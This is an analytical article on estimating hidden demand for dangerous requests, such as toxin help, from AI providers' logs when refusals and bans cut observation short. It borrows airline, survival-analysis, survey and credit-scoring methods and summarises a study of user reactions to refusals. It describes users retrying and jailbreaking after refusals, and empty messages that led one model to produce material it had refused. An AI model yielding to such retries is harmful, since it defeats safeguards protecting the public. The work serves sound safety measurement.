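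These errors are all much smaller than the 20–80% gaps that Weatherford and Pölt found between methods, probably because the simulated curves were nearly identical. Daily bookings followed a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent arrivals, with the same average rates for every curve in a set. The standard deviation of total demand was therefore only about 4% of the mean, and few flights could exceed their limits by much, so even a poor method would do well.

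Price, Fowkes and Hopman (2017), in *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining*, repeated the experiment and made the same criticism. The totals were almost exactly normally distributed, as EM assumes. Even when 98% of the late-demand curves were capped, the cap lasted only about eight days on average. In Emirates booking data, by contrast, the standard deviation was about 20% of the mean.

Price and colleagues then built more varied curves and capped half of them for the last 20 days. On the late-demand curves, EM's estimate of the overall mean was only 0.28% off. But it gave all 45 capped flights almost the same demand, within 0.3 bookings of the mean for the uncapped flights, and was wrong by about 58 bookings per flight. The caps were so far below typical demand that knowing a flight had reached its cap added almost no information about its demand. The overall mean was still accurate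 because the researchers had chosen the capped flights at random from each type of curve. Their own method, which fits a flexible curve to each flight's daily bookings, had a larger error in the mean (0.71%) but was wrong by only about 31 bookings per flight.

The most heavily capped data also determined which method had the smaller total error in *Evaluation of Unconstraining Methods in Airlines’ Revenue Management Systems*. Projection detruncation had a smaller total error than EM across the 16 simulated scenarios, but nearly all the error came from the cheapest fare class, where booking limits turned away the most people. In the other four classes combined, EM's squared error was about half that of projection detruncation. The study set τ to 0.4, which raises every estimate. This helped in the cheapest class, where both methods underestimated demand, but hurt in the others, where both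 already overestimated it.

A provider could therefore use a method that gets individual accounts wrong to estimate the total number of attempts, provided the errors cancel out, but not to estimate how many users would have made fifty attempts. Crystal and colleagues also tested EM on hotel data with 75% of the records capped, and its estimate of the mean was off by 1.72%, while its estimate of the standard deviation was off by 14.72%.

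### Small numbers

Most accounts never make toxin requests, so products with few bookings are a better guide to them than flights with hundreds. Kourentzes, Li and Strauss (2017), in *Unconstraining Methods for Revenue Management Systems under Small Demand*, studied car rentals at Heathrow Airport, where a typical product (a certain kind of car for a certain date and length of rental) attracts between 6 and 18 bookings. They ran 100 simulations of 100 booking curves each. When a curve had more than four bookings before the cap, the average error was 28.8% for averaging and 21.0% for the best method, a form of smoothing in which the trend can speed up or fade. With fewer bookings before the cap, the errors rose to 70.5% and 44.8%.

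These errors are for individual curves, so they are not directly comparable with the errors in the mean that Crystal and colleagues report. Much of the difficulty comes from small numbers. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, which is about 4% of the mean for a flight averaging 698 bookings, 23% for one averaging 19, and 71% for an account averaging two attempts. With so much random variation, a method can estimate the average well and still be badly wrong about almost every account.

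Long gaps also make smoothing unreliable, because a trend estimated from a row of zeros followed by one request means little. Crystal and colleagues found that once more than 10% of days had no bookings, a method that separately forecasts the size of each burst and the gap between bursts began to do better. For an account that asks about toxins three times in a month, nearly every day is empty.

Kourentzes and colleagues left out EM and projection detruncation, citing the 2007 paper for EM's poor results on small samples. The working-paper version doesn't quite support this. In its test with an average demand of 19, EM was one of the two most accurate methods. The paper's warning about small samples appears to be about having few booking curves, whereas the car rental problem is having few bookings on each curve. An AI provider may have thousands of accounts with two or three attempts each,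 so EM may still be an option if it uses a distribution suited to small counts.

The best results in the car rental study came from choosing the smoothing settings for a group of similar curves together. A provider would likewise need to pool data across accounts, since three attempts provide little information about any one user. Pooling assumes that users behave alike, which is doubtful if a few are much more determined than the rest.

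### Accounts banned at the third attempt

Suppose a provider bans every account at its third flagged attempt to get help with a toxin. The provider's hypothetical log covers 1,000 accounts over a period long enough that users who have stopped trying are unlikely to start again.

| What happened | Accounts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after one attempt | 600 | 600 |
| Stopped after two attempts | 240 | 480 |
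| Banned at the third attempt | 160 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,560 |

A simple model assumes that after every attempt, the user has the same chance *p* of trying again. The average number of attempts per account is then 1 / (1 − *p*). A bell curve would fit poorly because the most common number of attempts is one and nobody in the log can have fewer.

A *p* of 40% fits the log exactly. Of the 1,000 users, 400 made a second attempt, and of those 400, 160 made a third. Without bans, the expected total is 1,000 / 0.6, or about 1,667 attempts. The bans would therefore have prevented about 107 attempts, roughly two for every three banned accounts.

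EM arrives at the same answer by filling in the missing attempts. If the first guess for *p* is 50%, each banned user would have made *p* / (1 − *p*) = 1 further attempt on average, for a total of four. The completed log then has 600 + 480 + 640 = 1,720 attempts. Since every user eventually stops, 1,000 of those attempts were a user's last and the other 720 led to another attempt, so the new estimate of *p* is 720 / 1,720, or about 41.9%.

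In the next round, a *p* of 41.9% gives 0.72 further attempts per banned user. The completed log then has 1,675 attempts, and *p* falls to about 40.3%. Further rounds bring it to 40%. This case is simple enough to solve without EM, which becomes useful when ban limits differ between accounts or the chance of continuing depends on the subject or the type of user.

The figure of 1,667 is for a provider that kept refusing but never banned anyone. If the model answered instead, users might stop sooner because they were satisfied, or ask for much more. The figure also includes only flagged attempts. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, a user will have made 3.75 attempts on average by the third flag.

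Using the dates of the attempts could give a very different result. A straight line predicts six more attempts for a user who made three in the first ten days of a 30-day month, but 42 more for a user who made all three in the first two days. People who reword a refused question probably do so in a burst and then stop, like the booking curves with early demand, so smoothing would probably overestimate how many more attempts they would make.

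Daily message limits are a milder kind of cut-off because the user can come back the next day. Some of the requests blocked on Monday will appear in Tuesday's log. An analyst who adds an estimate of Monday's missing requests to the requests in Tuesday's log would count the postponed ones twice.

### The part of the curve nobody observed

The estimate of 1,667 assumes that users who have tried three times are no more persistent than users who have tried once. Suppose instead that each of the 160 banned users had a 90% chance of continuing after every attempt from the third onwards. They would have made nine more attempts each on average, or 1,440 in all, and total demand would be 3,000. The log would be the same, because it contains no fourth attempts.

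| Assumed chance of continuing after the third attempt | Attempts prevented by bans | Total without bans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,560 |
| 40% | 107 | 1,667 |
| 70% | 373 | 1,933 |
| 90% | 1,440 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 15,840 | 17,400 |

The log shows that the total is at least 1,560 but does not set an upper limit. A larger log wouldn't set one either. With a million accounts, the provider would know very precisely that 40% of users continue after each of the first two attempts, but it would still know nothing about how many would make a fourth.

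The provider also cannot determine the total by testing the model on the data it has. It could treat the second attempt as the point of the ban, estimate *p* from the 400 users who got that far, and predict that 160 would make a third. That prediction would be correct, but the total could still be 1,667 or 3,000.

A few unusually persistent users could have much the same effect as a sudden jump from 40% to 90%. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 users have a 39.4% chance of continuing after each attempt and the other ten have a 99% chance. The expected log has 600 accounts that stop after one attempt, 236.5 that stop after two, and 163.5 that the provider bans. Random variation could easily turn those numbers into 600, 240 and 160. Yet without bans, the expected total is 2,634 attempts, and 1,000 of them come from the ten persistent users, who are probably the ones the provider most wants to know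 about.

To choose between these possibilities, the provider has to observe some fourth and later attempts, and the cleanest way is to vary the ban limit at random. If the provider let 1,000 similar accounts continue to a sixth attempt, about 10 would reach it under the constant 40% model, compared with 117 if the chance of another attempt rose to 90% after the third. With the ten persistent users, about 19 would reach it, which is hard to distinguish from 10, so detecting them would take a higher limit. At a limit of 20, about eight accounts would reach the ban, compared with essentially none under the constant model.

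Raising the limit gives attackers more chances to find a wording that works. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a user with three attempts would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, and a user with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance. A provider might reasonably refuse to test a higher limit on pathogen requests but accept the test for less dangerous ones. It could instead leave the account open and refuse everything on the subject after the third attempt. That would be safer, but users who never get a partial answer may give up sooner.

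Delays in enforcement may provide some of the same information at no extra risk. If staff review flagged accounts in order of arrival, the length of the delay has little to do with how determined a user is, and some users will make a fourth or fifth attempt before their accounts are reviewed. But if reviewers start with the accounts that look worst, the delays are not close to random. Bans at the reviewers' discretion raise the same problem of informative censoring.

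### When the method has failed

In the extreme case where the provider banned every account at its first attempt, EM would return its starting guess for *p*. All 1,000 records would show only that the account made at least one attempt. Starting from a *p* of 50%, EM would fill in a total of 2,000 attempts and calculate a new *p* of 50%. Starting from 90%, it would fill in 10,000 and return 90%. The procedure would appear to have converged immediately because the estimate wouldn't change.

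In Crystal and colleagues' hotel data, every record for three of the four customer groups was capped. EM needs at least one uncapped record, so they raised the limits 10% at a time until they had one. A single uncapped record is enough to run the calculation but not enough to make the result reliable. A low overall share of capped accounts can also mislead. In the three-attempt example, only 16% of all accounts are capped, but the share is 100% among users who tried three times, and the dispute is entirely about those users.

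A provider can check how much its estimate depends on the assumed distribution by fitting several that match the observed counts about equally well. If the totals range from 1,667 to 3,000, it should report that range, with the assumption behind each figure. A method that gives almost every capped case the same value, as EM did for the 45 flights, is another warning sign. The constant 40% model does this by design, since it adds two-thirds of an attempt to every banned account, an amount that comes entirely from the model.

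Banned users who open new accounts are a further problem because they are counted more than once. Airline methods usually assume that a customer who can't get one fare doesn't add to demand for another. Crystal and colleagues consider this realistic for casino hotels but often wrong for airlines. It is also wrong for AI providers if banned users sign up again. Suppose that 50 people were banned, opened a second account, made three more attempts and were banned again, accounting for 100 of the 160 bans. The 1,000 accounts in the log then belong to only 950 people.

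The resulting errors work in opposite directions. The model adds about 33 attempts for the first accounts of those 50 people, even though the log already includes the 150 attempts they went on to make from their later accounts. It also counts one person's six attempts as two runs of three, so it underestimates how persistent people are. Linking accounts by payment details or devices would reduce both errors, but people who expect another ban have good reason to change these details.

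Users who know the rule may also stop just short of a ban. An airline passenger usually can't see the booking limit, but a user who is warned after two attempts can guess that a third will lead to a ban. Some of the 240 accounts that stopped at two may therefore have been deterred, but the model would count them as having lost interest. An unusually large number of accounts stopping one attempt before the ban would suggest deterrence, especially if the cluster moved when the provider changed the limit.

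## Estimating how far refused conversations would have gone

A ban cuts off a user's later attempts, but even a single refusal can end a conversation before its purpose is clear. Someone who wants to make a toxin might start with a question many people ask, such as what it does to the body. They might then ask how people have produced it and what equipment that takes, before asking for operational details that few people request, such as quantities and reaction conditions.

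Suppose a provider samples 1,000 conversations about a toxin. In 50, the user asks for operational detail. Another 700 end without such a request or a refusal. In the other 250, the system refuses a question before any such request. The analyst counts the 50 whether or not the system answered, because the aim is to measure what people ask for. The analyst ignores anything after the first refusal, since the refusal may have changed what the user wrote next.

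The quickest way to estimate what share of the 1,000 users would have asked for operational detail is to drop the refused conversations and divide 50 by 750, which gives 6.7%. This is correct only if the 250 refused users would have asked at the same rate as the other 750.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The 6.7% figure takes no account of how far each conversation had got before the refusal. A method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 does. Medical researchers use it to estimate, for example, how many patients survive five years when some leave the study early. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each interval, and every patient contributes to the calculation for as long as researchers can follow them:

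*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of patients still under observation in an interval and *d* is the number who die in it.

For conversations, the level of the question replaces time. Surviving a level means going on to the next one, and a user stopping by choice counts as a death. So *n* is the number of conversations in which the model answered a question at that level, and *d* is the number of those in which the user then stopped. A refused conversation drops out at the level of the refusal but still counts at the earlier ones. The table splits the same 1,000 conversations by level.

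| Level of question | Asked | Refused | Answered | User then stopped | User went on | Share going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General effects | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 570 | 380 | 40% |
| Production in outline | 380 | 80 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 66.7% |
| Materials and equipment | 200 | 120 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 62.5% |

Multiplying the three shares gives 16.7%, or about 167 conversations, two and a half times the quick estimate. Most of the difference comes from the 120 users refused at the third level. Of the users who got an answer there, 62.5% went on to ask for operational detail, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate adds 75 requests for those 120 conversations, while the quick calculation in effect adds eight.

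An analyst could easily misapply the method by also treating the 700 users who stopped as censored. The resulting estimate could be several times too high, because it would count how many people would ask for operational detail if nobody ever lost interest.

### Why refusals break the method's main assumption

The 16.7% still depends on the assumption that refused users would have gone on as often as answered users at the same level. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* describes the equivalent assumption in medicine, that at any point the patients who drop out must have the same chance of survival as those who stay.

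Researchers who apply the method to language models can usually avoid this problem because they end observation at a limit set in advance, whatever is happening in the conversation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows test dialogues for ten turns and records the first turn at which the model's safety score falls below a threshold. It treats dialogues that are still safe after ten turns as censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure, uses a limit of eight turns, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a limit of 20 steps.

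An outage has much the same effect. If a server failure had cut off the 250 conversations at a random moment, those at the second level would be a fair sample of all second-level conversations, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be sound. A message limit unrelated to the subject is nearly as good, though users who hit it have written a lot that day and may be more persistent than others at the same level.

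A safety filter, by contrast, stops a conversation because of its content. Suppose two users ask how people have produced a toxin, and one mentions a chemistry exam while the other asks how to avoid attracting attention. The filter is more likely to stop the second. As with bans, this is informative censoring, and the rate at which the remaining users continue probably underestimates how often the refused users would have continued. A filter designed to catch escalation comes close to an extreme medical case described in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, in which a patient disappears from a study "because failure is about to occur".

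Clinical trials have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Investigation of the efficacy of the short regimen for rifampicin-resistant TB* reports that, on the longer of two treatments, the odds of censoring were about six times as high for patients who had suffered one severe adverse event as for those who had suffered none. Patients on that treatment were also more likely to be censored after a positive tuberculosis culture, so some of the missing patients had probably relapsed.

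The trial's researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to patients who stayed but resembled those who left. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* calls this inverse probability of censoring weighting. A provider could do the same with its filter's scores. If the filter refused 75 of every 100 conversations with a certain score, each of the remaining 25 would count as four. This works if the score captures everything that makes the refused users different. But if the filter refuses every conversation above a threshold, no high-scoring conversations remain to be weighted.

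The bias may also be upwards. A nurse who asks about the symptoms of poisoning may trigger the filter but have no interest in producing poison. If most refusals were false alarms of this kind, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be too high. The log can't show the direction of the bias, because it contains no later questions from the users the system refused.

### Limits that need no assumption

An analyst who doesn't want to guess what the refused users would have done can still calculate how much their behaviour could matter. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the method, which he first proposed in 1989. In the example,

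true share = 75% × (50/750) + 25% × *q* = 5% + 25% × *q*

where *q* is the share of refused users who would have asked for operational detail. If none of them would have, the true share is 5%. If all of them would have, it is 30%. The gap between the limits equals the share of conversations refused, so a sample of a million conversations with the same refusal rate would leave it at 25 percentage points.

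Economists call this partial identification, which means the data and the assumptions narrow the answer to a range, not a single value. Picking a single estimate is equivalent to picking a value of *q*. The quick calculation sets *q* at 6.7%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate implies 46.7%.

With more missing data, the limits can be almost useless. Hund and Pagano (2013), in *Estimating HIV prevalence from surveys with low individual consent rates*, discuss a survey in the Lilongwe district of Malawi, where only 193 of 500 eligible people took an HIV test. About seven (3.7%) tested positive. The survey's organisers considered this implausibly low because the figure for the rest of the country was 13.2%. Without assumptions about the other 307 people, prevalence could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 62.8%. Hund and Pagano admit that nobody would present such a wide range as a result, but argue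 that it shows how little the data can establish when nothing is known about the people who weren't tested.

The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar approach to survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is a reason to look for defensible assumptions and to show what each one contributes. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

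When a filter responds to escalation, the analyst can make the fairly weak assumption that refused users would have been at least as likely to continue as answered users at the same level. The Kaplan–Meier estimate then becomes a lower limit, which narrows the range from 5–30% to 16.7–30%. The analyst doesn't have to specify how much more determined the refused users were.

Lowering the upper limit requires evidence that some refused users were harmless. Suppose reviewers read the 250 refused conversations and find 100 obvious false alarms, 50 at the first level and 50 at the second. If none of those users would have asked for operational detail, the upper limit falls to 20%. The lower limit falls too, because it was calculated by assuming that the false alarms were at least as likely to go on as everyone else. Applying that assumption only to the other 150 conversations gives a range of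 13.8–20%. A reader who doubts the reviewers' judgement can keep the earlier range of 16.7–30%, and one who also doubts that the filter picks out escalating conversations can use 5–30%.

Comparing groups with different amounts of missing data can also help. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie in the ranges 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If it is credible that all three groups have the same underlying rate, that rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. A provider could combine ranges from two filters in the same way if the users subject to each filter had similar intentions.

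### Selection models

A selection model produces a single figure by estimating how refusal and intent are related. James Heckman published the standard version in 1979, and *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) sets out its two equations. Applied to conversations, they are:

how far the user wants to go = *x*β + ε

how acceptable the filter finds the conversation = *w*γ + η

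The system answers if the second quantity is above zero. *x* and *w* are recorded features such as wording and account history, β and γ are their weights, and ε and η are the effects of everything unrecorded. If an unrecorded hostile tone makes refusal more likely and is more common among determined users, ε and η will be negatively correlated.

In Heckman's method, the analyst first estimates each conversation's chance of getting an answer and converts it into a correction term, which is largest for conversations that were answered despite a low chance. The analyst then adds this term to the equation for how far users go. Its coefficient reflects how closely the unrecorded causes of refusal are related to those of users' determination, which lets the analyst predict how far refused users would have gone. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone asks for operational detail, researchers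 use a variant called the bivariate probit.

One filter's log is not enough to determine that relationship. The basic problem has two observed probabilities and three unknowns (*Distribution Regression with Sample Selection*, 2018). Here the provider observes that 75% of conversations were not refused and that 6.7% of those included a request for operational detail. It doesn't know the filter's underlying tendency to refuse, the share of all users who would ask, or the correlation between refusal and asking. In a bivariate probit model, correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 all fit the observed totals exactly, but they imply true shares of 6.7%, about 12% and about 24%, respectively.

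The recorded features and the assumption of a bell curve can in principle identify the correlation, but *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) warns that such estimates can be poor in practice. The usual remedy is to find something that changes the chance of refusal without changing what users want, though the same paper notes that this is often infeasible. AI providers could use random variation in refusals. Account type is unsuitable because vetted security teams face fewer refusals and also ask different questions.

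*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) uses an HIV survey in rural South Africa to show how much such a variable can help. Only 45% of the women in the survey had test results, and 27% of those tested were HIV positive, so the worst-case range for all the women was 12% to 68%. Late in the survey, interviewers began offering some households a food voucher that did not depend on taking the test. Among women, 58% of those offered a voucher agreed to a test, compared with 42% of the others. The women who received vouchers also had a higher infection rate, which suggests that those who normally refused were more likely to be infected.

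The researchers estimated that 37% of all the women were HIV positive, using both the voucher and the interviewer's identity. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics such as age and education gave only 28%. For men, the same approach gave 21%, but the voucher alone gave 33%, with a confidence interval from 19% to 46%. Interviewers offered the vouchers only in the last ten weeks, not at random, so the estimates rely on the assumption that, after adjustment for the month, women who received one were otherwise similar to women who didn't.

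### What lenders learned about rejected applicants

Banks have worked on a similar problem for decades. A lender needs to predict repayment for all applicants, but it sees only whether the ones it accepted repay. Credit analysts call estimating the missing outcomes reject inference. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviewed the early methods. A few researchers have since tested such estimates on loans to people whom a lender would normally have rejected.

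Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone for a period in 1997. They ranked 9,668 applicants from England and Wales with a scoring model and divided them into five bands. Within a year, 10.8% of the top band had gone to debt recovery, compared with 55.1% of the bottom band and 33.4% of all applicants. A lender that had accepted only the top fifth and assumed that everyone else was similar would have underestimated the overall rate by a factor of three. If it had assumed nothing about the rejected applicants, the possible range would have been about 2% to 82%. If it had assumed they were at least as risky as the accepted ones, the lower limit would have risen to 10.8%, and the range would still have included the true rate.

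*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found a gap in the same direction at Monedo, an online lender. Of its accepted borrowers in Spain, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. The rate was 66% among 1,967 applications that the company had approved at random.

The corrections did little to close such gaps. Crook and Banasik trained one model on the top band alone and another on all the bands, and tested both on applicants from every band. The first classified 70.2% correctly and the second 73.7%. Re-weighting the top band to resemble all applicants lowered the first model's accuracy to 69.8%. They also used the model to guess which rejected applicants would have repaid and then retrained it on those guesses, which they found "both useless and harmless".

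Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, show why re-weighting failed. In the group with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance, 37 accepted applicants stood in for 4,641 people. Of the 37, 84% had repaid, compared with 61% of everyone below the top band. They had probably been accepted for strengths that the estimate missed. Similarly, a conversation that scores as dangerous but gets past the filter may be milder than its score suggests. If so, giving it a large weight would make refused users look milder than they are.

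Selection models did no better in the same study, which found "negligible benefit" from using them alone or with re-weighting. Banasik and Crook argue that these models can help only when lenders base decisions on something that also predicts repayment and is missing from the analyst's records. If an automated filter decides entirely on recorded scores, the model has no such hidden factor to correct for. In Kozodoi and colleagues' comparison of ten approaches on the Monedo data, the best Heckman model performed about as well as ignoring rejected applicants. Labelling all rejected applicants as bad risks performed worst. The researchers' own method, which guesses outcomes only for selected rejected applicants, reduced the average share of bad loans among those a lender would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%.

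These results are more discouraging for a provider than for a lender. A lender mainly needs to rank applicants, and a model trained only on accepted ones did that fairly well. Crook and Banasik found that knowing the overall repayment rate would have raised the first model's accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6%, but their estimate of that rate from accepted applicants was too inaccurate to help. A provider estimating latent demand needs the overall rate itself. Both lenders learned it by giving loans to people they would normally have rejected. A provider might do something similar with mildly risky questions, but it could not responsibly give out toxin recipes to see who asked for more.

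## Measuring how users react to a refusal

AI companies have unintentionally run a rough version of the lenders' experiment. A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an identical prompt in another. If users write back less often after the refusal, the difference estimates how many the refusal put off.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), short for "refusal aversion in the wild", turned this idea into a method and applied it to 354,127 conversations with 15 models. The method uses only existing logs, so nobody has to answer a dangerous question to see how users react.

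### The same prompt, refused and answered

Kireyev used conversations from two collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M records visitors to a research site trying out different models between April and August 2023. The other is a fuller version of WildChat that includes the risky conversations missing from the public release. Its users talked to OpenAI models through a free chatbot, and the conversations Kireyev used run from April 2023 to July 2025.

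An AI judge labelled whether the model's first reply in each conversation was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after that reply. Kireyev described each prompt with a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The analysis included only prompts with a risk score above 0.01.

That is a low bar, and the examples Kireyev prints are mostly violent or abusive fiction, insults, and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The results should not be taken to describe people who want a toxin recipe.

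The simplest comparison is between a refused prompt and a near-identical one that was answered. In one pair, Vicuna-13b received the same request for a violent gangster speech in two conversations. The user who was refused left, while the user who got an answer continued the conversation. Pairing prompts by risk score alone is much cruder. It matched a request for Python code to destroy the world with a medical exam question about a facial nerve. For Vicuna-33b, refusals reduced the share of conversations that continued by an estimated 32.8 percentage points under this cruder matching, compared with 12.8 when the prompts also had to be similar in content.

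Matching discards every conversation without a close partner. Kireyev's main estimate keeps them all, using a technique called augmented inverse-propensity weighting. It requires two predictions for each prompt: *e*, the chance that the model refuses it, and *m*, the chance that the user would write again if the model answered. If *Y* is 1 when the user did write again and 0 otherwise, then

effect = [sum over refused of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered of (*Y* − *m*) × *e*/(1 − *e*)] / number refused

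The first sum compares what refused users did with a prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The second checks the same kind of prediction against what users did when they got an answer, giving most weight to the prompts the model was most likely to refuse. Each prediction comes from models trained on other conversations.

One prompt asked for a synopsis of an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo received it ten times, refused nine times and answered once. After one of the refusals, the user left. The predicted chance of another message after an answer was 29.3%, so this conversation adds −0.293 to the total. The user who got the answer also left, although the predicted chance of another message was 37.1%. With a weight of 0.988, that conversation adds +0.367, because the user's departure suggests that the predictions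 for such prompts are too high.

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning that in a large enough sample it gives the right answer if either the prediction of refusals or the prediction of users' behaviour is right. It can't correct for information missing from both predictions. For example, people who write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the safeguards) may use a phrase that changes how likely the model is to refuse but that the embedding doesn't capture. The estimate will then mix the effect of the refusal with the habits of those users.

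Kireyev therefore used a test by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to make the result statistically insignificant. Strength here means how many times higher the factor would make the odds of refusal for one of two matched prompts than for the other. The required strength was more than three for six of the 13 most precise estimates. For the original GPT-4 it was 6.3. For others it was close to one, often because there were too few informative pairs.

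### Seven clear losses

Kireyev calls one model's conversations from one source a cell. Some models appear in two sources, which brings the total to 19 cells. Thirteen of them had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The table shows how refusals changed the share of users who sent a third message. "WildChat, risky" is an extra-large sample of prompts above the risk threshold, and "WildChat, general" is ordinary traffic to which Kireyev applied the threshold afterwards.

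| Model | Source | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
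| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven cells show a clear loss, from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six are compatible with no effect. Most users of these chatbots stop after one reply anyway, so a loss of 13 points is a large share of those who would have continued. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of refused users wrote again, compared with 27% or 28% if the model had answered, so the refusals ended roughly half the conversations that would otherwise have continued.

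Users whom Koala refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than users it answered, but adjusting for the prompt reduces the gap to 3 points. People who send riskier prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, and Koala refused those prompts more often. A company that relied on the raw gap would have overestimated the effect of its refusals by a factor of seven.

The effect also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample, on the same site and over roughly the same period. The effect declined steadily across the three GPT-4 versions from March 2023 to January 2024, but the users may have changed along with the models.

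None of these numbers is a reliable estimate for a current product, because the newest model in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample from November 2023, 93% of the conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once, often with nearly the same prompt.

The labels are another source of error. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89% of replies. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with only the second judge's labels, the results for the three GPT-4 versions still held, but the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Soft refusals cause much of the disagreement, because a reply that declines one thing and offers another could reasonably be labeled a refusal or an answer.

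### The users who kept trying

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's users seemed noticeably more likely to write again after a refusal, by 8.2 points. That rise would be statistically significant if the conversations were independent, but many came from the same people, and allowing for this made the standard error more than six times as large. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with answered prompts from different users, the rise shrank to 1.9 points, because the apparent effect came largely from individuals who kept resubmitting.

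Kireyev had an AI judge classify all 3,046 third messages that followed a refusal in the 13 cells, and 2,000 that followed an answer. The first five rows of the table exclude empty messages.

| Third message | After a refusal, all cells | After an answer, all cells | After a refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 60.8% |
| Escalates or tries a jailbreak | 19.5% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
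| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Empty messages, as a share of all | 13.0% | 0.7% | 41.0% |

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request, the same as the average for all 13 cells. But 41% of the messages after a refusal in this cell were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other. Sending an empty message makes the model generate another reply, and in a spot check the model frequently produced the material it had just refused. Counting empty messages as retries raises the share of messages that retried or escalated to 87%.

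Most people who write back after a refusal are trying their request again, so the average effect is a poor guide to misuse. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo sample, about 14 of every 100 refused users wrote again, whereas 27 or 28 would have done so if they had received an answer. Applying the average shares in the table gives 2.7 jailbreak attempts per 100 users after refusals and 1.8 after answers. This calculation is rough because the shares come from all the models and the answered prompts were milder. Still, refusals could halve the number of people who continue while increasing the number who try to break the safeguards.

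An invented example shows how completely an average can hide this. Of 1,000 refused users, 960 are casual and 40 are determined.

| | Would continue after an answer | Continue after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 960 casual users | 240 | 96 |
| 40 determined users | 20 | 36 |
| All 1,000 users | 260 | 132 |

The average effect is a loss of 12.8 points, close to the GPT-4 Turbo result, but it combines two opposite reactions. Refusals make casual users less likely to continue and determined users more likely to, which raises the determined users' share of those who continue from 8% to 27%. A company that looks only at the average might miss the second reaction. Estimating the effect separately for accounts with a history of retries would help, if the company can link their conversations and the group is large enough.

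### What happens outside the conversation

The method doesn't distinguish between a user who gives up and one who starts again in a new conversation. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, Kireyev found two conversations from the same internet address, in the same month, that contained the same well-known jailbreak, word for word. The model refused in one, which ended there, and answered in the other, which continued. Taken alone, the refused conversation looks as if the user lost interest. Such cases aren't rare. In the three largest risky samples, both conversations came from the same address in 77–84% of the closely matched pairs.

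Anyone who came back the next week, opened another account or took the question to a different model also counts as having stopped. Users who wrote "thanks" or changed the subject are counted as having continued. An analyst interested in dangerous requests would do better to use later attempts at the same request as the outcome, across all of a user's conversations, although linking those conversations raises the account problems again.

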